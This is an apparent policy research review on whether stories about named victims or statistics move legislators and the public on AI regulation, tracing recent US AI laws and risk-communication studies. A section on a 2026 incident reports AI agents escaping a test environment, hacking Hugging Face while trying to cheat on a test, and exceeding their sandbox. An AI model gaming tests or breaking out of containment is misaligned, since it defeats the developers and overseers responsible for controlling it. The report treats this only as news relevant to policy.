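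The officials did not pay more attention to stories, however. Given a headline about wildfires and one about drought, around 80% chose the drought headline whether or not it quoted someone affected. Senninger and Seeberg's *Why Politicians Click* also gives little evidence that politicians look for stories. It compared how much several kinds of information, including news stories, interested elected and aspiring politicians, and found that statistics on a problem and public opinion interested them most.

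### When a family's story fails with legislators

*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a story affects legislators' support for actual policies. In autumn 2019, the researchers invited every US state legislator with a working email address to take part, and they analysed the answers of 623. Some legislators read a story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who could not find affordable childcare for their two children. Others read arguments for public spending on childcare, both the story and the arguments, or nothing.

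None of the messages raised support for the policies. On a seven-point scale, legislators who read the story were 0.27 points less supportive than those who read nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also 0.36 points less likely to say they would discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staff member for a brief. That result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and Winett and colleagues tested several outcomes, so it is fairly weak evidence that the story did harm, though better evidence that it did not help much.

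The same messages had worked on the public in a separate study that autumn, where the story raised support for childcare policies among Americans of both parties. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had already debated childcare, had voting records to defend and use stories themselves, so they may be more sceptical of other people's. Many Democrats also already supported the policies so strongly that their support had little room to increase. Party made far more difference than any message, with Republicans almost three points less supportive than Democrats.

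Legislators may be easier to persuade on AI, because fewer of them have a long record to defend. That advantage will shrink as they vote on more AI bills. The childcare result is also a reason not to assume that a message that works on voters will work on the people they elect.

### Emails about AI policy

The largest experiment on AI messages to legislators took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The six versions of the email each contained a story, expert information or background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either ethics or economic and international competition. All six invited legislators to a webinar.

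One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone in the office clicked on a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the background emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emails on ethics also did as well as emails on competition in both parties. These results show no sign that a named victim such as Williams was especially engaging, though the comparison of ethics and competition includes emails with expert information as well as emails with stories.

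The increases are relative, so they may sound larger than they are. If 3% of offices had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to about 4%. The links in the emails also differed. Emails with stories or expert information linked to more material on AI, while the background emails linked to the think tank's website. Some of the extra clicks may therefore show only that people would rather read about AI than about a think tank.

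Clicks are also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. Clicking takes almost no effort, a staff member may do it without telling the legislator, and someone who opposes regulation may click to see what the other side is saying. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but it still shows interest in the subject rather than support for a bill. At most, the experiment shows how to get a legislator's office to look at something, which is useful to know because AI is a low priority for most politicians.

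Other email trials suggest that who receives an email matters at least as much as whether it uses a story or a fact. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four trials on subjects such as Covid-19 and police violence. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and writing to members of the relevant committee raised engagement most often. In a trial on harmful childhood experiences, local economic data made Democratic legislators more likely to open an email but had no such effect on Republicans. Local framing is hard to apply to extinction, which would affect every district equally.

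Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on AI. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022. An email that seemed informative in 2021 may now be one of dozens on the same subject, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### What officials think about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in spring 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, but the surveys cannot rule out others.

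If ChatGPT was the cause, a product that people could try seems to have changed opinion far more than messages such as the article on AI's risks that Palm and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because Hatz and colleagues measured the share of people who agreed, while Palm and colleagues measured average support.

Officials mostly expected familiar harms. Between 2025 and 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. For this audience, a plain explanation of what the technology does and what their own council could do about it may be more useful than a more frightening message.

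*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators from the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that called its benefits tremendous and its risks easy to deal with. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) chose the first statement at similar rates. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

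Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Even so, the results match the pattern that Roniger found among the public and Hatz and colleagues found among local officials, in which Republicans and Democrats worry about many of the same things but disagree about what the government should do.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators argued over particular bills. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first said that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and the bill passed without opposition. In other states, too, legislators tended to divide by party over racial bias and agree about transparency.

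In the Idaho case, the sponsor changed the bill as well as the argument for it, so framing may not be the only reason it succeeded. The original version required proof that the software was free from bias, while the final one required only openness. Some legislators may have cared more about the lighter requirement than about the new description.

Jacobson and colleagues think the parties agree more easily when AI appears to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one they already fight over. By that reasoning, loss of control over AI, on which neither party has a traditional position, should divide legislators less than racial bias does. A new federal agency to prevent loss of control would still raise the old argument about the size of government.

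### Briefings and demonstrations

Campaigners who meet lawmakers often report that frank or vivid presentations work. Soares, for example, claims that elected officials respond better to talk of superintelligence than to talk of deepfakes. He may be right, but officials who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, and they may also respond favorably out of politeness. Without a similar group of officials who heard about deepfakes instead, nobody can tell how much the choice of subject affected their responses.

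The non-profit CivAI instead shows lawmakers what AI can do. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, used its training tool with election officials. He told Pluribus News (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*) that more people understood the danger afterwards, and that seeing a deepfake of yourself "changes you". His account also lacks a comparison group, but it is plausible for deepfakes because the demonstration is a small-scale version of the harm itself. To see the danger in a test where an AI system evades its overseers, an official would also have to believe that the same behaviour could end in catastrophe.

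In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes testing the effect of briefings while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random, so that he could compare the positions of legislators who had heard about a bill with those of legislators who had not. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by randomly assigning legislators to a briefing on extinction or one on deepfakes, then recording who sponsors or votes for a bill that addresses both.

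Experiments that give legislators different briefings are difficult to run because legislators talk to each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a group on the messaging app Signal in which Democratic state lawmakers share information about AI bills and what lobbyists tell them. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, set aside a weakened section on independent audits partly because members of the group feared it would limit what other states could demand. Through a chat like this, a legislator in the comparison group could quickly hear about the extinction briefing. Researchers would therefore need to assign whole legislatures to one briefing or the other. Campaigners who warn one office about deepfakes and another about extinction should also expect the two offices to talk to each other.

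## Which AI harms led to laws

Experiments on legislators mostly measure clicks, ratings and stated intentions, but since 2023 American lawmakers have passed AI laws. Some followed harm to a child whose name was widely known in the debate, and others concern disasters that have not happened. If the common advice is right, the first kind should pass more easily.

### A deepfake case and a federal law

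On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that someone had used AI to turn ordinary photos of her into nude ones. Another student was sharing the pictures through Snapchat accounts, and within a day students were sharing fakes of nine girls, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). Her mother, Anna McAdams, began contacting politicians in December. Republican senator Ted Cruz's office replied in April 2024, and Cruz later met her in Washington. Snapchat removed the accounts only after his staff contacted the company.

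Berry campaigned for a federal law on national television and at the Capitol. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it in April with two votes against, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Cruz called Berry the impetus for the bill, though in the White House's *ICYMI* (2025) he also praised three other people by name.

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets a prison term of up to two years for knowingly publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether the image is real or a convincing fake. The maximum is three years if the image shows a minor. Platforms must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. They had a year to prepare before this duty took effect in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) reports that it had already sent letters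 reminding 15 large companies of the duty by then. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the agency then sent warnings to several unnamed platforms over possible violations. It is too early to tell from these letters whether platforms now remove images faster.

The Act deals well with Snapchat's failure to respond, the part of Berry's case that Cruz could do something about. It would have done less about the original harm, because the pictures had spread through the school long before a 48-hour deadline would have passed. It also does not ban the tools that make such pictures.

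The two House members who voted against the bill, both Republicans, feared censorship. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) makes the same objection at length, while agreeing that the harm is serious. The bill's text partly supports this worry. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but it may face FTC enforcement for leaving up an unlawful one, so its safest policy is to remove whatever people complain about. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed the bill.

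### Two deaths and California's chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and campaigned for new laws. California state senator Steve Padilla proposed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

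Adam Raine was still alive then, so his death cannot have prompted the bill. But his parents sued OpenAI two weeks before the final votes, and the lawsuit may have helped the bill pass. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Raine's father, Matthew, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California bill four weeks later.

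SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might otherwise think it is human, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Companies must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Injured people can sue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singles out this right as a possible source of large damages claims. It is doubtful that these rules would have saved Raine, because if ChatGPT urged him to seek help as often as OpenAI says, it was already doing much of what the law requires.

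Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. According to Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids* (2026), it would have banned companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. In his veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces, Newsom objected to what he saw as an effective ban and promised to develop another bill the following year.

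That promise led to SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the signing. OpenAI, which she and her husband were suing, announced its support the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The main opponents were trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which considered the rules too prescriptive. Another group told the California Assembly that the bill would cost start-ups disproportionately.

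Adam's Law goes much further than SB 243. From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot, and they must submit to independent audits. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the default settings for children limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and stop the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations. These limits are more relevant to Raine's case than another referral to a helpline.

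But the law is looser for older teenagers. Its memory rule has exceptions for teenagers aged 16 and over, and companies only have to let parents switch off access altogether if the child is under 16. Raine was 16 when he died. The child protections don't apply to adults unless a company gives them to everyone instead of checking ages.

### Laws against catastrophes nobody has seen

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. No particular incident had prompted the bill, which would have required leading AI companies to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits and keep a way to shut down their models. OpenAI's leaders and eight Californian members of Congress opposed it. The members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Newsom, according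 to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the larger companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

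*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakness of California's law, SB 53, to industry lobbying. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers' concessions included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and letting companies keep risk assessments of their internal models confidential. The remaining requirements were close to existing practice, and Wiener's own statement, published by the California Senate, describes SB 53 as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

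New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 despite opposition from technology investors and trade groups. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. One of these changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The signed law gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

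Neither law does much to prevent a catastrophe directly. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because legislators may choose the wrong rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait. The defence is reasonable if the evidence reaches the government in time and somebody acts on it.

### Votes on data centres

In November 2026, American voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters were responding to plans for large buildings near their homes and to worries about electricity prices and water, not to a death or accident. The industry opposed the measures and lost almost everywhere.

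These votes are the clearest exception to the idea that people act on an AI harm only when it has a named victim. Residents knew that they themselves would be affected. A town is also a small group in which nearly everyone bears the harm, and that factor mattered most in Jenni and Loewenstein's studies.

Voters could also act directly, without persuading a governor, and companies bore much of the cost. A measure can keep a data centre out of a town, which is all many residents want. It does not stop the developer from building in another county or change how companies test the models they train there. The November votes are therefore better evidence of willingness to act on a local harm than on catastrophic risk, for which they are poor evidence.

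### Did the named victims make a difference?

Measured by speed alone, the laws with named victims had no clear advantage.

| Law | Harm that prompted it | From harm to signing | From first bill to signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Fake images of Berry and others, October 2023 | 20 months | 11 months |
| SB 243 | Setzer's death, February 2024 | 20 months | 8 months |
| Adam's Law | Raine's death, April 2025 | 17 months | 7 months |
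| SB 53 | None | Not applicable | 9 months, or 20 from SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act | None | Not applicable | 9 months |

The similarity is partly due to California's legislative calendar. The legislature introduces most bills in the first weeks of the year and has to finish by the end of August or mid-September, so a bill that passes in its first year takes about eight months, whatever its subject.

The votes differed more, although both bills passed easily. In the same week of September 2025, the California Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 to 1 and SB 53 by 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Of the Assembly's 80 members, 20 did not vote on SB 243 and 28 did not vote on SB 53.

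Newsom's vetoes are more informative, because he vetoed strict bills on both catastrophic risk and chatbots and signed a milder version of each. So the burden on companies predicts his first decisions better than whether there was a named victim. But within a year of the chatbot veto, he signed a demanding chatbot law with compulsory independent audits. More than two years after he vetoed SB 1047, the strict catastrophe bill, California still does not require outside audits of how companies guard against catastrophe.

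Raine's story may be the reason, but there are several other possible explanations. All the victims whose cases led to these laws were children, and messages about children rank well even when they don't mention anyone by name. Adam's Law also came amid broader action over social media. Meta had just agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it harmed young users, and state legislatures had passed more than two dozen child-safety bills that year, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

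Lobbying also differed. Large platforms supported the Take It Down Act and OpenAI supported Adam's Law, but the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated helped defeat it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order also told officials to exempt child-safety rules from the federal law they were drafting to override state ones. Companies that oppose a chatbot law therefore have less federal support than companies that oppose SB 53.

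A comparison of laws that passed also leaves out the victims whose cases led to no law. Robert Williams, whose wrongful arrest featured in Schiff and Schiff's emails, told his story to Congress in 2021, but no federal limit on police use of facial recognition followed. Six months after Garcia and Matthew Raine testified, the White House was still asking Congress for legislation to protect children from AI. The record shows that a named victim is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass, but the five laws are too few and too different to show how much a victim raises a bill's chance of passing.

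### An incident without a human victim

Events in the summer of 2026 came closer to a test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, had got out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Hundreds of agents took part, and neither company knew at first. Anthropic and Meta later reported breaches by their own agents.

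The Hugging Face hack hurt nobody, and its victim was a company that Nvidia was buying for nearly $13 billion, as Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* notes, so the public had no one to pity. But it had already happened and people could ask who was to blame, both of which make a harm easier to respond to.

Warnings from inside the industry followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction soon afterwards. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local.

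**Congress.** Within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House cited it when they introduced a bill to require "kill switches". In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an explanation (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley told the hearing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

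The main House bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, also appeared that July. It would require AI companies to be open about risks, undergo audits and report incidents. Its sponsors introduced it only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they must have drafted it earlier. The incident therefore cannot have prompted the bill, though the sponsors did use it to argue for the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill in November to cover more kinds of incident and to let stricter state laws stand.

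By 4 December, Congress had passed none of these bills. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas might become law. Proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to independent senator Bernie Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Democrats had won both chambers in November but would not take control until January, and Trump could still veto any bill they passed.

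In June, the Trump administration had asked companies to voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models. The administration was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI disclosed it, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). In September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord under which internal and outside auditors would assess safety. The accord leaves room for regulation later.

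California already had a law meant for this kind of danger, SB 53, but a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident fell below its threshold for a report. Although the law is aimed at catastrophes that have not happened, it counts a company's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but not if this happens during an evaluation, as it did here.

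Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress when he commented, believes the bill would have covered the incident. Because the bill was vetoed, no court will test his reading. Its audits are a stronger argument for it. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate only if they examined no more than 18 days of activity and did not judge the company's safeguards. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

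California's attorney general is investigating, and OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill on safety plans and incident reports that he withdrew earlier in the year. States may act sooner than the federal government, but most legislatures don't meet again until January.

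Four and a half months after the Hugging Face incident, there had been talk but no law. It was too early to conclude that this was because the incident had no human victim. At the same point after the attack on Berry, no federal bill existed and Cruz's office had not yet answered her mother's message. By that measure, the response to the Hugging Face incident was well ahead. A fairer judgment will be possible in the spring of 2028, when as much time will have passed since the incident as passed between the attack on Berry and the signing of the Take It Down Act.

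The incident has shown that an AI failure can lead to hearings, bills and investigations even without a grieving family. It does not show that the warnings about extinction had the same effect, because the breaches and the warnings came within weeks of each other and politicians often cited both.

### How one case can distort a law

Even when a named victim's case helps a law pass, the law may not be a good one. The best-studied example comes from crime. In July 1994, a man with earlier convictions for sexual offences murdered Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old who lived across the street from him in New Jersey. Three months later, the state passed Megan's Law, which requires the authorities to tell residents about certain offenders living nearby. Other states and Congress soon passed similar laws.

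In *Megan's Law* (2008), Kristen Zgoba and colleagues evaluated the New Jersey law using 21 years of crime figures and the records of 550 sexual offenders released before and after it took effect. Sexual offences were already declining when the law began, and they found no sign that it reduced reoffending or the number of victims. The counties that replied to their survey were spending about $3.9 million a year on it. A study of this size could miss a small benefit, but there is reason to expect little from the law's design. Most people who sexually abuse children are relatives or acquaintances of the child, and many have no earlier conviction, so warning residents about a known offender nearby addresses an uncommon form of the crime.

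A vivid case can also make a law too broad. After a man with a long criminal record kidnapped and murdered 12-year-old Polly Klaas in 1993, California adopted a "three strikes" law within months. People with two serious or violent convictions could receive 25 years to life for any third felony, and one man received that sentence for stealing golf clubs. Voters narrowed the law in 2012. Few politicians want to vote against a bill associated with a murdered child, so such bills may get less scrutiny than they need.

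The method risks this result but does not make it inevitable. Lawmakers used the story of Ryan White, a teenager who caught HIV from a treatment for haemophilia, to win support for the Ryan White CARE Act of 1990, but the act funds care for people with HIV however they became infected.

Even AI laws that respond to an incident rather than a person could go wrong in the same way as Megan's Law. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 would make companies monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face incident fits that description almost exactly, but the change would not cover a model that sabotages safety research inside its own company or helps a user make a pathogen.

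## Describing an AI harm that has not yet happened

Campaigners for the Take It Down Act could describe what had happened to Elliston Berry. People who want a law against AI-assisted pandemics have no such case, and the law is meant to prevent the first one. They have to describe an event that may never happen, to people who remember nothing like it. Two recent experiments in which people wrote about their own futures, and surveys about a film shown in 1983, address similar problems.

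### Writing a disaster into one's own life

In the experiments reported in *The As-If Machine*, people spent six or seven minutes writing about what their own lives would be like after a policy had failed. They first answered questions about their circumstances. An AI system used the answers to write an opening, then suggested a few words whenever the writer paused. The 1,007 people in the first experiment wrote about facing a 14-month wait for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. The 894 people in the second wrote about life after a cyberattack had disrupted satellites.

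For comparison, some participants read an expert-written story on the same subject. Others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then measured *psychological distance* and asked about policy. Psychological distance is how far away a risk feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood.

| Effect of writing about one's own life, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
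|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

The table also gives a rough idea of how well the expert-written stories worked. The science story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. Science funding felt closer to its readers than to people who had written about something unrelated, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but the readers were no more supportive of it. A risk can therefore feel closer without people wanting the government to do more about it.

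The researchers suspect that many people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. Among everyone else, the effect was close to zero. However, the researchers also changed the questions between the experiments. In the first experiment, participants answered only two attitude questions, one of which was how much American science had benefited them over the past decade. Imagining a wait for a doctor has little bearing on that.

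Neither experiment was about AI risk. If the researchers are right that familiarity weakens the effect of a personal story, such a story would build less support for AI regulation in general, which has been in the news for years, than for a measure few people have heard of, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The details that made the stories vivid also made them harder for some people to believe. The 14-month wait was among both the most often praised and the most often criticised features. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Both problems seem likely with stories about an AI catastrophe. The method also suits disasters that most people would survive, because people can imagine a week without card payments but cannot continue their own life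 story past human extinction.

The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the writing, so the experiments do not show how long the effects last, but the surveys about the 1983 film give some idea.

### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which a nuclear war destroys the area around Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (2012). Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as having changed both public opinion and policy, but surveys from the time contradict their claim about public opinion.

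*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than a dozen studies of the film. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more often and became more pessimistic about food, shelter and their own chances of survival. The emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks, and the increase in how often people thought about nuclear war faded after several weeks. But study after study found no change in views on arms control or defence spending, whether researchers asked minutes or months later.

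One reason is that 77% of Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union agreed to one too, so support had limited room to grow. Support for AI safety rules is now similarly high. Another reason is that the film showed a disaster but no remedy. President Ronald Reagan watched a tape six weeks before the broadcast and wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that it had left him "greatly depressed" and that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent, but campaigners hoped the same film would persuade people to support a freeze.

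Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned people across the country before and after the film on the night it was broadcast. They found no change in views on nuclear arms. The one surprising change was a rise in support for the president.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reported larger effects. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, but they felt less able to make a difference. Fiske, who had the two researchers' earlier reports, concluded that the film had essentially no effect on whether people felt able to make a difference. A drop in that feeling would matter because, in the studies Fiske reviewed, antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in how often they thought about nuclear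 war and in believing that they could help prevent it.

Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. The publicity around it or other news may have caused them. For example, West Germany's parliament approved the arrival of new American missiles two days after the broadcast. The public's fear of nuclear war also predated the film. Powell notes in a master's thesis on the period that people's expectation of such a war had peaked in 1982.

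A successful film about an AI catastrophe might therefore draw more attention to the issue for a few weeks. That could help campaigners who already have a bill before a legislature, but the attention would probably fade before others could draft one.

### One risk described five ways

Suppose AI adds 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance that somebody makes and releases a pathogen that kills 10 million people. Both figures are invented, because nobody has measured either. A speaker could describe this risk in several ways.

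| Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths | AI-assisted pandemics will kill an average of 10,000 people a year. |
| Individual risk | Your chance of dying in an AI-assisted pandemic this year is about 1 in 830,000. |
| Familiar comparison | An AI-assisted pandemic could kill two-thirds as many people as Covid-19 did in 2020 and 2021. |
| Real incident | In 2025, researchers reported that AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that checks DNA orders. |
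| Fictional victim | Marta, a nurse in Ohio, treated some of the first patients. Nine days later, her daughter said goodbye to her through a window. |

The expected number of deaths is useful because it combines probability and size, so listeners can compare the risk with other causes of death. But in most years nobody would die, and in a very rare one 10 million people would, so no actual year would match the expected number. The number is also only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected toll could be anywhere from 100,000 deaths a year to 100, and a speaker who gives only the figure of 10,000 leaves out that range.

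The individual risk comes from dividing those 10,000 deaths by the world's population, so it is just as uncertain. It measures people's own danger, which may be what they most want to know, but it also makes the problem easy to dismiss. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 1 in 4 million. In another study it cites, people offered about the same amount for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

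Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks one person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but that a government cannot if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them will die. The invented pandemic risk gives a similar figure of about 410 expected deaths a year among 340 million Americans. The individual risk is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to support a law, although it may be a reasonable one for deciding whether to buy a mask.

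The comparison with Covid-19 makes the size of the disaster easy to grasp, since most adults remember the pandemic, but it leaves out the probability. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so a speaker who wanted to play down the risk could use the same invented figures to say that cars kill 120 times as many people as AI-assisted pandemics would on average.

Some evidence suggests that comparisons help people judge a risk. In experiments that Sunstein describes, people felt far more threatened by radiation from nuclear waste than by an equal risk from radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. Outrage at nuclear waste affected them about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, the outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

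Of the five descriptions, only the one about a real incident needs no invented facts. In that incident, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign dozens of toxins and other dangerous proteins, and the software many DNA suppliers use to catch suspicious orders missed many of the redesigned proteins. Focus groups suggest that an incident can persuade people who distrust warnings from company heads.

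But the incident shows only one step towards an attack. An attacker would also have to make the pathogen, keep it alive and release it. The researchers worked on computers and did not try to build the proteins. An update to the software caught nearly all the versions most likely to work. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so the study is weaker evidence about pandemics than it first appears. A speaker who left out these facts would mislead people without saying anything false.

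Marta's story conveys what a pandemic would be like for one family. It doesn't show how likely a pandemic is or how many others would die, and because it is made up, it is not evidence. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told, even if it makes the story easier to believe. Experiments on identified victims give little reason to think that Marta's story would persuade people better than an equally clear account of many patients. The story could still help explain how an attack would unfold, if the speaker says it is fiction.

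### Is it fair to make a risk vivid?

People who defend vivid descriptions argue that plain figures mislead too. If 10 million deaths and 10,000 deaths produce much the same feeling, someone who reads only the numbers has not understood the difference. A vivid description would bring their concern closer to matching the size of the harm.

Trippenbach and colleagues go further and recommend using the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They acknowledge that Adam Raine's death leads people to believe such cases are more common than they may be. Using the heuristic this way is harder to defend as a correction, because it replaces one mistaken impression with another.

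Sunstein's main objection is that vivid descriptions exploit *probability neglect*. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is. His main evidence is a study in which people said what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. As the chance of the outcome rose from 1% to 99%, the median offer rose from $1 to $18 for the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

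Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, and others read a gruesome description of the disease.

| Risk of cancer | Average offer, plain wording | Average offer, gruesome wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
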